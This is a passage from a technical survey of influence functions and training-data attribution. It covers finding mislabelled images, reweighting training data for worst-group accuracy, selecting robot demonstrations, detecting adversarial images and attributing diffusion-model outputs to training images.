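| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 56.41 | 62.25 | 61.99 | 59.91 |

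The ensemble, which averages validation dot products over five copies of the network, gained almost six points on CIFAR-100N but at most about one point on CIFAR-10N. Each "nothing removed" figure comes from a single training run, so luck could explain part of the smaller gains. With a vision transformer, the ensemble raised average accuracy from 68.9% to 70.1% across these four datasets and one of animal photographs.

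Using a trusted validation set gave no clear advantage over self-influence. Averaged over the five datasets, a single dot product with the validation gradient gave 82.27%, and the self-influence version gave 82.45%. LiSSA gave 82.05% with the validation set and 82.22% with self-influence.

These accuracies don't show how many wrong labels the methods found. In the noisiest datasets, about 20,000 of the 50,000 labels are wrong, so removing 2,500 images eliminates at most an eighth of the errors.

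### Labels biased against a group

Labelling bias means that labelling errors affect one group more than another. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) simulated this bias by taking 11,791 MNIST images of 4s and 9s and relabelling a random 20% of the 9s as 4s. They trained a small convolutional network and scored each training image by its average influence on the test images the network got wrong. To save computation, they kept only the diagonal of the Hessian.

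At one threshold, the influence scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels (roughly 1,070 of 1,190) and 0.4% of the right ones (about 40). Of the labels flagged, 96% were wrong (the precision).

The results were much weaker on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, to negative. Wrong labels still tended to score as more harmful than right ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had changed labels. If half the scans were originally positive, 10% of all the labels were wrong, and ten scans picked at random would include three or more wrong labels about 7% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the ResNet-18 may not have learned the scans well, and that computing the Hessian for only its last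 layer may have made the scores less reliable.

Both tests are easier than some real cases of bias, because the wrong labels were scattered at random within one class. Most labels among similar images were still right, as in the second row of the cat table. If doctors had instead missed the condition in most scans of young women, those scans would be like the last row of the table, and self-influence would flag the few correct labels among them. A validation set with correct labels for young women could still reveal the problem, but one labelled by the same doctors would not, because the classifier's repeated mistakes would match its labels.

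### Training loss, confident learning and rare images

The simplest detector ranks the training images by their loss, which takes one pass through the data and no gradients. For a two-label classifier that trains only its last layer, self-influence is

e² × (x · H⁻¹x),

where x is the image's features and e is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the image doesn't have. The loss is −ln(1 − e), which also rises with e. The two rankings differ only because of the second factor, which is large for images with unusual features.

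This factor can help or hurt the search for wrong labels. A cat of a common breed labelled "dog" might have e = 0.9 and a second factor of 1, which gives a self-influence of 0.81 and a loss of 2.3. A correctly labelled cat of a rare breed might have e = 0.3 and a second factor of 9, which gives the same self-influence but a loss of only 0.36. Loss ranks the mislabelled cat first, while self-influence scores the two equally. But the rare cat could have the same numbers if its label were wrong and the classifier had almost memorised it. Self-influence would then put near the top of the list an error that loss would miss.

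Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, avoids memorisation by splitting the data into parts and predicting the labels of each part with a classifier trained on the others. For each class, it averages the probability that the classifier gives that class over the images labelled with it. An image is suspect if its probability for a class other than its label is above that class's average. The method takes several training runs but works with any classifier, including one whose parameters are hidden. When Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used it on ten popular test sets, crowd workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors.

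Yang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues mostly compared attribution methods with one another, so their results don't show whether influence scores find more wrong image labels than loss or confident learning. Koh and Liang compared self-influence with loss, but in a spam test. Loss takes almost no extra work to compute, so it makes sense to try it first, and to use self-influence if memorised errors are a concern.

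Rare but correct images are a problem for all these detectors, since a classifier often gets them wrong when it hasn't seen enough similar images. Jørgensen and colleagues found scans with odd patterns or artefacts among the most harmful X-rays. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang trained many models on random subsets of ImageNet to measure a related quantity, how much training on an image helps a model classify that same image. The images with high values included both atypical and mislabelled ones, and removing them all lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

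A validation score can distinguish mislabelled images from rare but correctly labelled ones if the validation set includes similar rare images. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare breed should then have a positive score, because removing it would make the classifier worse at recognising that breed. If the validation set has no such images, the score gives little reason to keep the photograph.

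### Correcting labels instead of removing images

If a person checks every flagged image, wrongly flagging rare ones wastes only a little time. Removing flagged images automatically is riskier, because it can delete most of the examples of an uncommon breed or disease. Correcting a wrong label also keeps the image available for training.

The influence formula can estimate the effect of a correction without retraining. Correcting a label is the same as removing the image with its old label, z, and adding it with its new label, z′, so the parameters move by about

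(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z, θ₀) − ∇L(z′, θ₀)].

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* proposes an update of this kind but prints the two gradients in the opposite order, which would push the model towards the wrong label. In the earlier example with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose the 10 was a mistyped 1.0. The old gradient is −6 and the new one is 3, so the formula moves the estimate by (−6 − 3)/4 = −2.25, from 4 to 1.75, which is exactly the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 1. The formula is exact here because correcting the value leaves the curvature unchanged, whereas removing the 10 changed the curvature and so gave an error.

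Multiplying the validation gradient by this move predicts how the correction would change the validation loss. A program could try every possible label for a flagged image and suggest the one with the largest predicted fall in loss. Kong, Shen and Huang proposed a similar way of relabelling training data in 2021. If a dataset has many similar classes, a person should probably still confirm the suggestion, since a wrong correction adds an error that nobody will be looking for.

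### How many images someone has to check

The number of images to check per error found is 1 divided by the precision. If 5% of labels are wrong, random checking finds one error in every 20 images. Checking a list with 50% precision finds one in every two.

Precision depends on the noise rate as well as the detector. Suppose a detector flags half of the wrong labels and 2.6% of the right ones in a set of 100,000 images:

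| Share of labels that are wrong | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Precision | Images checked per error | Same, checking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,000 | 2,080 | 83% | 1.2 | 5 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2,470 | 50% | 2.0 | 20 |
| 1% | 500 | 2,574 | 16% | 6.1 | 100 |

The detector is equally good in each row, but at 1% noise a reviewer has to check five times as many images to find each error as at 20%. Experiments that change 10% or 20% of the labels therefore overstate the precision the same method would have on a carefully labelled dataset. However, the detector saves more work over random checking at 1% than at 20%, because random checking then finds very few errors.

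At 5% noise, checking all 4,970 flagged images at ten seconds each would take about 14 hours. This would miss the other 2,500 wrong labels, which would take longer to find because the rest of the list has few errors.

An AUC also gives a rough estimate of how many images someone would have to check to find each error. If the scores of right and wrong labels followed two bell curves of equal width, Li and colleagues' AUC of 0.84 would mean that about 44% of the top 5,000 images were mislabelled, or one error for every 2.3 images checked. An AUC of 0.68 would give about 23%, or one error for every 4.3 images, compared with one in ten for random checking. Real scores are unlikely to follow bell curves exactly, so the actual numbers could be quite different.

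### How accurate the scores need to be

Influence scores can find mislabelled images only if wrong labels score higher than right ones on average. Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking, and errors in individual scores matter only if they mix mislabelled images with correctly labelled ones. If someone has time to check only 1% of the images, the top of the ranking matters most, and two methods with the same AUC can differ in how many mislabelled images they place there.

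Influence scores can find mislabelled images even if they predict leave-one-out retraining badly. For the three-layer MNIST network, none of the methods that Deng and colleagues tested agreed well with leave-one-out retraining, but most found wrong labels better than chance, and some did so almost perfectly. A mislabelled image can have a large gradient, and so a high score, even when the score is far from the true change in loss.

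Li and colleagues' experiments show whether closer agreement with retraining helps. They gave each group of parameters, such as a layer, its own weight in the score, chosen to make the top-ranked training images stand out from the rest. They then measured both the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests predictions for models retrained on random subsets, and the AUC for wrong labels:

| Network | Method | LDS | AUC for wrong labels |
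|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-18 | TracIn with weights | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | TRAK with weights | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformer | TracIn | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Vision transformer | TRAK | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer | TracIn with weights | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Vision transformer | TRAK with weights | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Within the same network, methods with a higher LDS mostly detected wrong labels better. The exception was the ResNet-18 with weights, where TracIn and TRAK had nearly the same LDS but TRAK's AUC was 0.07 higher. The pattern did not hold across networks. Plain TracIn on the vision transformer had the lowest LDS in the table but detected wrong labels better than any method on the ResNet-18. Choosing a different network therefore improved detection more than most of the changes to the scoring method.

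In Yang and colleagues' tests, average accuracy after removal was lower with EK-FAC (81.26%) than with a plain dot product (82.27%), which was more than 100 times faster to compute. Someone cleaning a dataset can therefore start with a fast score and count the wrong labels among the top few hundred images. If there are few, a different network or score may be worth trying before checking thousands more.

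## Can influence scores make a vision model more robust?

A classifier trained on correctly labelled images can still fail once people use it. A face classifier may be accurate on average but inaccurate for old women, because its training set had few of them. A bird classifier may learn to recognise water instead of waterbirds. A model trained on one hospital's patients may do badly on another's. Someone may also alter an image slightly to fool the model.

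Engineers usually repair the first three failures by scoring the training images as they do when searching for wrong labels, but against a validation set of cases where the model should do better, such as photographs of old women. They then remove or down-weight the images with negative totals and retrain the model. The method's main attraction is that only the validation images need group labels, which most large training sets lack.

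### Four children in the hospital records

The clearest example uses patient records rather than images. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training set had 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, each described by 127 features. It included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four children were readmitted patients. The model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set.

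The influence scores revealed the cause, but inspecting the model didn't, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. For a randomly chosen child that the model got wrong, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had returned had strongly negative scores, and the one who hadn't returned had a strongly positive score.

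This case is clearer than most real ones will be, because the loss was convex and only four records contained any information about children. In a set of photographs, thousands of images may each contribute a little to an error. The three harmful records were also correct, and deleting them would leave the model with only one child to learn from, so it is better to restore the missing records of children. Influence scores can show which part of the data is causing the problem, but the missing data has to come from elsewhere.

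### Removing images that harm the worst group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) applied the method to image classifiers in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*. They aimed to raise worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. A group combines a label with another attribute, such as "old" and "woman".

D3M uses TRAK to score each training image on each validation image, then averages the scores within each group. It combines the group averages into one number for training image i:

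Aᵢ = Σ w_g τ(g)ᵢ, with w_g = exp(ℓ_g) / Σ exp(ℓ_h).

Here τ(g)ᵢ is the image's average score on group g, ℓ_g is the classifier's average loss on that group, and both sums run over all the groups. Groups with a high loss therefore get more weight. Suppose there are only two groups, old women with a loss of 1.5 and old men with a loss of 0.3. Their weights are 0.77 and 0.23. A training image that scores −0.2 for old women and +0.5 for old men gets a total of −0.04, so D3M removes it. With equal weights the total would be +0.15, and D3M would keep the image.

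Jain and colleagues tested D3M with ResNet-18 classifiers on three image tasks:

- CelebA-Age has 50,000 training photographs of celebrities, labelled young or old. Young women and old men outnumber young men and old women by four to one.
- CelebA-Blond asks whether a celebrity has blond hair. Women appear in 94% of the blond photographs.
- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and the rarest group has only 56 training images.

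These are the worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced validation data | Validation set | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Reweighting by group | Training and validation sets | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 |
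| Dropping images until groups are equal | Training and validation sets | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 |

D3M's gains over ordinary training are large, and they didn't come from lowering accuracy on the other groups. The average of the group accuracies also rose, from 78.0% to 81.1% on CelebA-Age and from 83.4% to 91.5% on Waterbirds.

D3M has less of an advantage over plain reweighting, which tied with it on CelebA-Age and came within two points on CelebA-Blond. Reweighting also takes a single training run, while Jain and colleagues computed their TRAK scores from 100 classifiers, each trained on half the data. Reweighting is probably the better first choice for someone who already has group labels for the training set. If only the validation set has group labels, retraining the last layer is an alternative that takes little compute, and it did slightly better than D3M on Waterbirds. That may be partly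 because the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images from the rarest group, more than the training set has.

D3M's choice of images matters. On CelebA-Age, it repaired the classifier by removing about 10,000 images, while equalising the group sizes requires removing 30,000. Removing random images, either from the whole training set or only from the larger groups, raised worst-group accuracy less efficiently.

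The most harmful types of removed image included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and many of these photographs had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair marked as grey. Part of D3M's gain may therefore come from deleting wrong labels. Removing the five most harmful types entirely, without using individual scores, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. This rule is easier to explain than a list of 10,000 photographs, but it achieved only about 60% of D3M's gain.

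### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

An engineer often doesn't know which groups to look for. Jain and colleagues' automatic version, Auto-D3M, assumes that a classifier relies on different training images for a neglected group than for other images. It works on one class at a time:

1. Put the influence scores in a table with one row per validation image and one column per training image.
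2. Find the table's top principal component, the direction along which the rows differ most.
3. Split the validation images in two according to where they fall along this direction, with 35% in the less accurate group.
4. Treat the two halves as the groups and run D3M.

This raised worst-group accuracy to 76.0% on CelebA-Age, 83.8% on CelebA-Blond and 81.0% on Waterbirds, without group labels. The CelebA-Age result is slightly higher than D3M's.

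Jain and colleagues then looked for hidden groups in ImageNet. The principal components separated tench (a kind of fish) photographed with people from tench photographed alone, and cooked cauliflower from raw. For four classes, they sorted the test images into groups by hand and measured accuracy before and after the repair:

| Class and weaker group | Ordinary training | D3M | Auto-D3M | Accuracy on all of ImageNet after D3M |
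|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf, red coat | 22.6 | 52.4 | 39.3 | 63.7 |
| Tench, by presence of a person | 78.1 | 86.9 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| Cauliflower, not cooked | 63.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 63.7 |
| Strawberry, not on a plate | 35.6 | 51.9 | 50.5 | 63.9 |

Overall accuracy had been 64.0%, so the repairs did almost no damage elsewhere. But each class has only 50 test images. If half of them belong to the weaker group, one image changes that group's accuracy by four points, so Auto-D3M's gain of two points for tench could easily be chance. The gain of almost 30 points for red wolves is much less likely to be. These results show that the method can work on ImageNet one class at a time. Repairing many classes together would be harder, because an image that harms one class may help another.

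### Scoring every class separately

Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, deal with such conflicts by giving each training image one score per class. An image with negative scores for every class should be removed. Most images help some classes and harm others, but a combination of them can still help every class. Suppose one image scores +3 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another scores −1 for cats and +3 for dogs. Giving both more weight improves both classes, an option that is missed if the only choice is which images to delete.

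Nahin and colleagues first checked whether the summed scores predict how accuracy changes after retraining. They computed EK-FAC scores for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, removed the 10% of training images most helpful to one class, retrained, and measured the change in accuracy on all ten classes. They repeated this for each class, and then for the most harmful images. Removing harmful images raised accuracy on the target class, and removing helpful ones lowered it. Across all classes, the summed scores and the changes in accuracy had a Spearman correlation above 0.8.

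To improve chosen classes, the method gives each training image a weight for the next epoch. A linear program chooses the weights that maximise the total influence score for the target classes while keeping every class's total at or above a minimum. A genetic algorithm searches for good minimums by trying many settings and recombining those that give the best accuracy after one epoch of training.

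The gains from this reweighting are less convincing than the correlation. With CIFAR-10 classes 2 to 5 as targets, these were the accuracies in percent around the last epoch:

| Class | Before the last epoch | After an ordinary last epoch | After a reweighted last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| 3 | 72.4 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| 4 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| 5 | 75.8 | 81.0 | 79.5 |

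Ordinary training did better on two of the four target classes. The comparison also gives reweighting an advantage, because the genetic algorithm keeps the best of many trial epochs while ordinary training gets only one attempt.

The method did better on a harder dataset, 55,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into 11 broad classes. Accuracy on all four target classes was higher than after an ordinary epoch, with the largest difference being 40.4% against 32.7%. Average accuracy over all 11 classes was also higher, at 42.1% against 39.7%. But accuracy on one non-target class fell by 6.5 points from the previous epoch.

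Nahin and colleagues also compared their method with increasing the loss on the target classes. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with two target classes, their method reached 78.0% and 82.7%, compared with 77.0% and 82.0% for increasing the loss. With about 1,000 test images per class, differences of a percentage point or less are weak evidence that the scores were worth computing.

Their only test on a vision transformer used TinyViT, a small model, on CIFAR-10. In the last of 50 epochs, accuracy on the two target classes rose from 41.2% to 43.6% and from 32.8% to 34.4%. They don't report the accuracy after an ordinary last epoch, so normal training might have produced the same gains.

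Down-weighting training examples instead of deleting them works on tables of personal data as well as on images. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds up each record's influence on a privileged and an unprivileged group. In one version, every record that helps the privileged group and harms the unprivileged one gets the same reduced weight. In the other, a linear program gives each record its own weight, changing the weights as little as possible while meeting targets for fairness and accuracy. For logistic regression on seven datasets, individual weights did only slightly better, cutting the measured unfairness by more than half in 19 of 28 comparisons, against 17 for the shared weight.

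### Choosing demonstrations for robots

A robot can learn a task by imitating people. They demonstrate it many times, and a network called a policy learns to predict their next movement from the robot's camera images and other sensor data. A low prediction error doesn't guarantee success, because small errors can build up until the robot drops an object it is holding. An engineer therefore wants to know how each demonstration affects the robot's success rate, but the success rate has no simple gradient.

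Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, solve this with a standard result from reinforcement learning. Let R be +1 when a trial run succeeds and −1 when it fails. The gradient of the average R equals the average of R times the gradient of the log-probability of the actions the robot took. Computing it requires only a record of some trial runs, not a model of how objects move. Putting this gradient into the influence formula gives

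score of a demonstration = average over runs of (R/H) × Σ Σ a(run step, demonstration step).

Here H is the number of steps in a run, and the two sums cover every pairing of a step in the run with a step in the demonstration. The quantity a, which Agia and colleagues compute with TRAK, estimates how much training on the demonstration step raised the log-probability of the robot's action. A demonstration gets a positive score if it mainly made the actions in successful runs more likely, and a negative score if it mainly made those in failed runs more likely.

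Influence scores can flag demonstrations that look fine on their own. Every demonstration in the training set completes the task, but some use a technique that the robot copies badly or that fails when conditions change. The same formula can rank newly recorded demonstrations, so an engineer can choose which ones to add.

Agia and colleagues used influence scores to choose less than a third of the demonstrations in RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and trained state-of-the-art policies on them. They report similar gains on physical robots, where the scores also helped separate demonstrations that shared a misleading cue. Some simpler measures of demonstration quality did worse than choosing at random.

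The estimate depends on the trial runs. If the robot fails in only two of 50 runs, the scores contain little information about what causes failure, but more runs take time and wear out equipment. Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), tests how many runs the method needs, both for policies that use camera images and for policies that receive a numerical description of the scene.

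### Detecting images altered to fool the model

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it. Removing training images does little to prevent these errors. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) instead used influence scores to detect such images at test time.

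One detector of attacked images compares the training images that influence functions rate as most helpful to the prediction with the new image's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. For an ordinary photograph, the two lists tend to overlap. An attack moves the photograph to an unusual place in feature space, and the lists overlap less. The detector finds the most helpful and most harmful training images, calculates how far each is from the new image and where it ranks among the neighbours, and passes these numbers to a logistic regression trained on ordinary and attacked images.

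Cohen and colleagues tested this on ResNet-34 classifiers, each trained on 49,000 images, against six kinds of attack. The AUC for telling attacked images from ordinary ones was between 0.95 and 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.96 and 1.00 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-100 it was at least 0.96 for four attacks but only about 0.75 to 0.77 for the other two. For one attack on CIFAR-10, using only the distances to the most helpful images worked almost as well as using all the measurements.

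The detector was slow because it had to compute influence scores over the training set for every new image. Even in their tests, Cohen and colleagues scored only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) later described a detector that uses no influence scores and takes under five milliseconds per image. Its AUC matched or exceeded the earlier detector's on the same kinds of attack, including about 0.94 on the two that had been hard to detect on CIFAR-100.

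A detector also has to withstand attackers who know about it. Cohen and colleagues simulated one by changing an attack so that the altered image stayed close to the training images most helpful to the original. Detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 92.0% to 90.8%. But this attacker didn't know the detector's parameters, and the detector looks up the training images most helpful to the altered image, not the original.

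Such tests by a defence's own inventors have a poor record. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried to test them against informed attackers. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, built a general attack that makes altered images resemble ordinary ones in every layer of the network. It weakened all four single-image detectors they tried, one almost to chance level. Neither team attacked Cohen and colleagues' detector, and no independent test of it seems to exist. Kaya and colleagues' attack would probably weaken it too, because the detector relies on distances in feature space, which the attack disguises.

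### When the scores don't add up

Repairing a model by removing training images depends on the influence scores having the right sign and the images' effects being additive. If the sign is wrong for many influential images, the engineer deletes useful data and keeps harmful data. The summed scores are also a poor guide to the effect of removing thousands of images if the individual effects aren't additive.

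Averaging the scores over many validation images makes their signs more reliable. Independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of images, so averaging over 100 images makes them ten times smaller. Errors shared by every validation image, such as those from a poor approximation of the Hessian, don't shrink. The order of the images within the removed group doesn't matter.

In 2017 Koh and Liang called the effect of removing large groups of training examples an open question. In 2019 they and two co-authors found that the predicted and actual effects correlated well on real datasets, though the predicted sizes were often far off. They also showed that the correlation need not hold in general. Later evidence on deep networks is mixed. Nahin and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8, while Basu and colleagues' group correlations for a ResNet-18 never exceeded 0.21. Nahin and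 colleagues removed carefully chosen tenths of the data and measured accuracy on whole classes, which makes the effects much easier to distinguish from training noise.

A small example shows how the sums go wrong. Suppose a classifier looks only at the background, and its training set has 100 photographs taken over water, 95 of waterbirds and 5 of landbirds. The best fit gives every photograph over water a 5% probability of "landbird". For a landbird over water, the formula gives each of the 95 waterbird photographs a score of −0.01. Adding these scores predicts the effect of removing several:

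| Waterbird photographs removed | Sum of scores | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| 50 | −0.50 | −0.69 |
| 90 | −0.90 | −2.30 |

The sum of the scores is accurate for ten photographs but much too small for 90. The error can be far larger for helpful images. Removing all five landbird photographs would make the classifier give landbirds over water a probability of zero, so the loss would be infinite. Each of the five scores +0.19, which adds up to a predicted increase of only 0.95.

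The signs of the scores can also change as images are removed. If an engineer weights the two kinds of bird by their losses, as D3M does, each waterbird photograph has a combined score of about −0.009. Removing every image with a negative score would delete all 95 waterbird photographs, and the classifier would then call every bird over water a landbird. The right number to remove is 90, which leaves five of each kind. Each remaining waterbird photograph then has a combined score of zero, but scores computed at the start don't reflect this.

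Jain and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on CelebA-Age, where removing every image with a negative total removed slightly more images than was best. They also removed about a fifth of the training set, which is near the limit of the approximation. Even MAGIC's predictions become visibly less accurate when that much data is removed.

An engineer can reduce the error by removing images in batches and recomputing the scores after each batch, but with TRAK that may mean training a new set of classifiers each time. It takes less computation to keep the original ranking, retrain with several cut-offs, and choose the cut-off with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. This only requires the scores to rank the images well enough, because retraining determines how many to remove.

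## Can a generated image be traced to the training images behind it?

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. During training, a program adds a random amount of noise to a training image, and the network learns to predict that noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction,

L(x, θ) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²,

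where x is the training image, ε is the noise, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The time step t, often between 1 and 1,000, sets how much noise goes into the noisy image x_t. In text-to-image models, a caption guides every step.

Attribution is harder here than for a classifier, because a generated image has no correct label. People usually want to know how much less likely the model would have been to produce the image without certain training images, but that probability is hard to compute. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses stand-ins such as the training loss on the generated image or a lower bound on its log-probability. The loss varies a lot with the time step and the noise, so an estimate from a few samples is unreliable. Scale adds to the difficulty, because the largest public training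 sets contain billions of captioned images.

Retraining tests are still possible, because two diffusion models trained separately on the same data turn the same starting noise into almost the same image. *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) shows that the images stay very similar even if the second model trains on a random 60% of the data. Researchers can therefore remove the images that a method ranks highest, retrain, start from the same noise and see whether the picture changes. But this stability means that most training images matter very little to any one output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that with enough data, the probability of generating a given image hardly depends on which half of the data the model learned from.

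### Influence functions and TRAK for diffusion models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the diffusion loss in the influence formula, treat the generated image as the test image, and approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC. They tested this on small diffusion models, some trained on all of CIFAR-10 and others on two of its classes. They removed the 2% or 10% of training images ranked most influential, then retrained. The loss on the generated image rose more than when they removed images chosen by TRAK or its variant D-TRAK.

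The signs of the scores were less reliable. The formula often predicted that removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated image, but in practice removing them mostly raised it.

D-TRAK comes from Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*. It replaces the gradient of the loss with the gradient of ‖ε_θ‖², the squared size of the network's prediction. This makes little sense in theory, because ‖ε_θ‖² doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right. Yet D-TRAK had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) for generated images in every setting:

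| Training data | Model | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | Trained from scratch | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | Trained from scratch | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| ArtBench, two painting styles | Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| ArtBench, five painting styles | Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Zheng and colleagues trained only a 25.5-million-parameter add-on to Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, so the scores cover the paintings used for fine-tuning and none of the original training images. For the two-style set, they removed each method's 1,000 top-ranked paintings, retrained, and compared 60 new images with those generated before the removal. The median similarity, measured with CLIP's features, was 0.77 after removing D-TRAK's top-ranked paintings and 0.84 after removing TRAK's, so D-TRAK had found paintings with more influence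 on the generated images.

### Making the model forget the generated image

The influence formula gives the same number if the training image and the test image swap places. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, use this symmetry. They make the model forget the generated image and then check which training images it has forgotten as well:

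1. Move the parameters from θ₀ to θ′ = θ₀ + (α/n) F⁻¹ ∇L(generated image, θ₀), which raises the loss on the generated image. F is the Fisher information matrix, a stand-in for the Hessian that keeps the model from forgetting everything else, and α sets the step size.
2. Score each training image z by how much its loss has risen, L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ₀).

For a small step, the score is about (α/n) ∇L(z, θ₀) · F⁻¹ ∇L(generated image, θ₀), which is the influence formula with F in place of H and an extra factor α. Unlearning has the advantage of measuring the change in each training image's loss directly instead of extrapolating linearly.

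Wang and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on a text-to-image model trained on the 118,287 captioned photographs of MS COCO. For each of 110 generated images, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images that each method ranked as most influential, then retrained from scratch, which took almost 4,000 training runs in total. Removing the images picked by unlearning raised the loss on the generated images the most, although removing those picked by D-TRAK changed their pixels more.

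Unlearning is slow because it has to measure the loss on every training image again for each query. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, trained a small network to imitate its rankings. The network converts each image and its caption into a list of numbers, so that influential training images end up close to the generated image. After that, attribution is a nearest-neighbour search. These are the results of the MS COCO test, with the rise in loss multiplied by 1,000:

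| Method | 500 images removed | 4,000 images removed | Time per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Nearest neighbours in DINO features | 4.8 | 8.1 | 12 milliseconds |
| TRAK | 5.2 | 7.1 | 3.8 minutes |
| D-TRAK | 5.4 | 9.6 | 47 seconds |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 9.8 | 2.3 hours |
| Unlearning with EK-FAC | 5.8 | 10.7 | 2.3 hours |
| Network imitating unlearning | 5.3 | 9.4 | 19 milliseconds |

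DINO is a network that learned its features from unlabelled images. Removing training images at random raises the loss by 3.5 whether 500 or 4,000 are removed, so this increase probably comes from retraining itself. After subtracting this increase, the imitating network achieves about 80% of the effect of the method it imitates.

Wang and colleagues also built a version for Stable Diffusion v1.4 that searches LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. Retraining Stable Diffusion many times would take far too much compute, so they checked only whether the fast rankings agreed with those from unlearning among the 100,000 nearest neighbours of each generated image. The fast version learned its rankings from unlearning, so if unlearning picks the wrong images at this scale, the fast version does too.

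### Newer methods and a failed replication

Serrà and colleagues propose another unlearning method, MUCS. While making the model forget the generated image, MUCS also trains it on the original data to protect its other abilities. Training stops when the model predicts the generated image about as badly as an untrained network would. The score divides each change in loss by the sum of the losses before and after unlearning, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for 0.33 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counts for 0.09.

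Their test removes the top 2% of training images for each of 20 generated images, all at once, and retrains. They report an AUC, the probability that an image changes more after this removal than after removing the same number of images at random. MUCS scored 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.84 on ArtBench-10 and 0.76 on MS COCO. Their own implementation of the 2024 unlearning method scored between 0.51 and 0.55, hardly better than chance.

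That conflicts with the MS COCO results in the table above. Serrà and colleagues used a different kind of network and tuned the older method only on CIFAR-10, and they suggest that its settings are hard to get right. That probably explains the conflict, so anyone applying unlearning to a new generator can't assume it works without a retraining test.

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, measure something closer to the generated image itself. Their method, TID, estimates how much the network's output on noisy copies of the generated image would change without a given training image. A second network, TIDE, imitates TID's rankings and attributes an image in milliseconds, faster than the model can generate it. They compared both with earlier methods, including *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), or DAS, a relative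 of TRAK that also targets changes in the predicted noise. The AUCs are averages over four measures of image similarity:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in CLIP's features | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| D-TRAK | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DAS | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MUCS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

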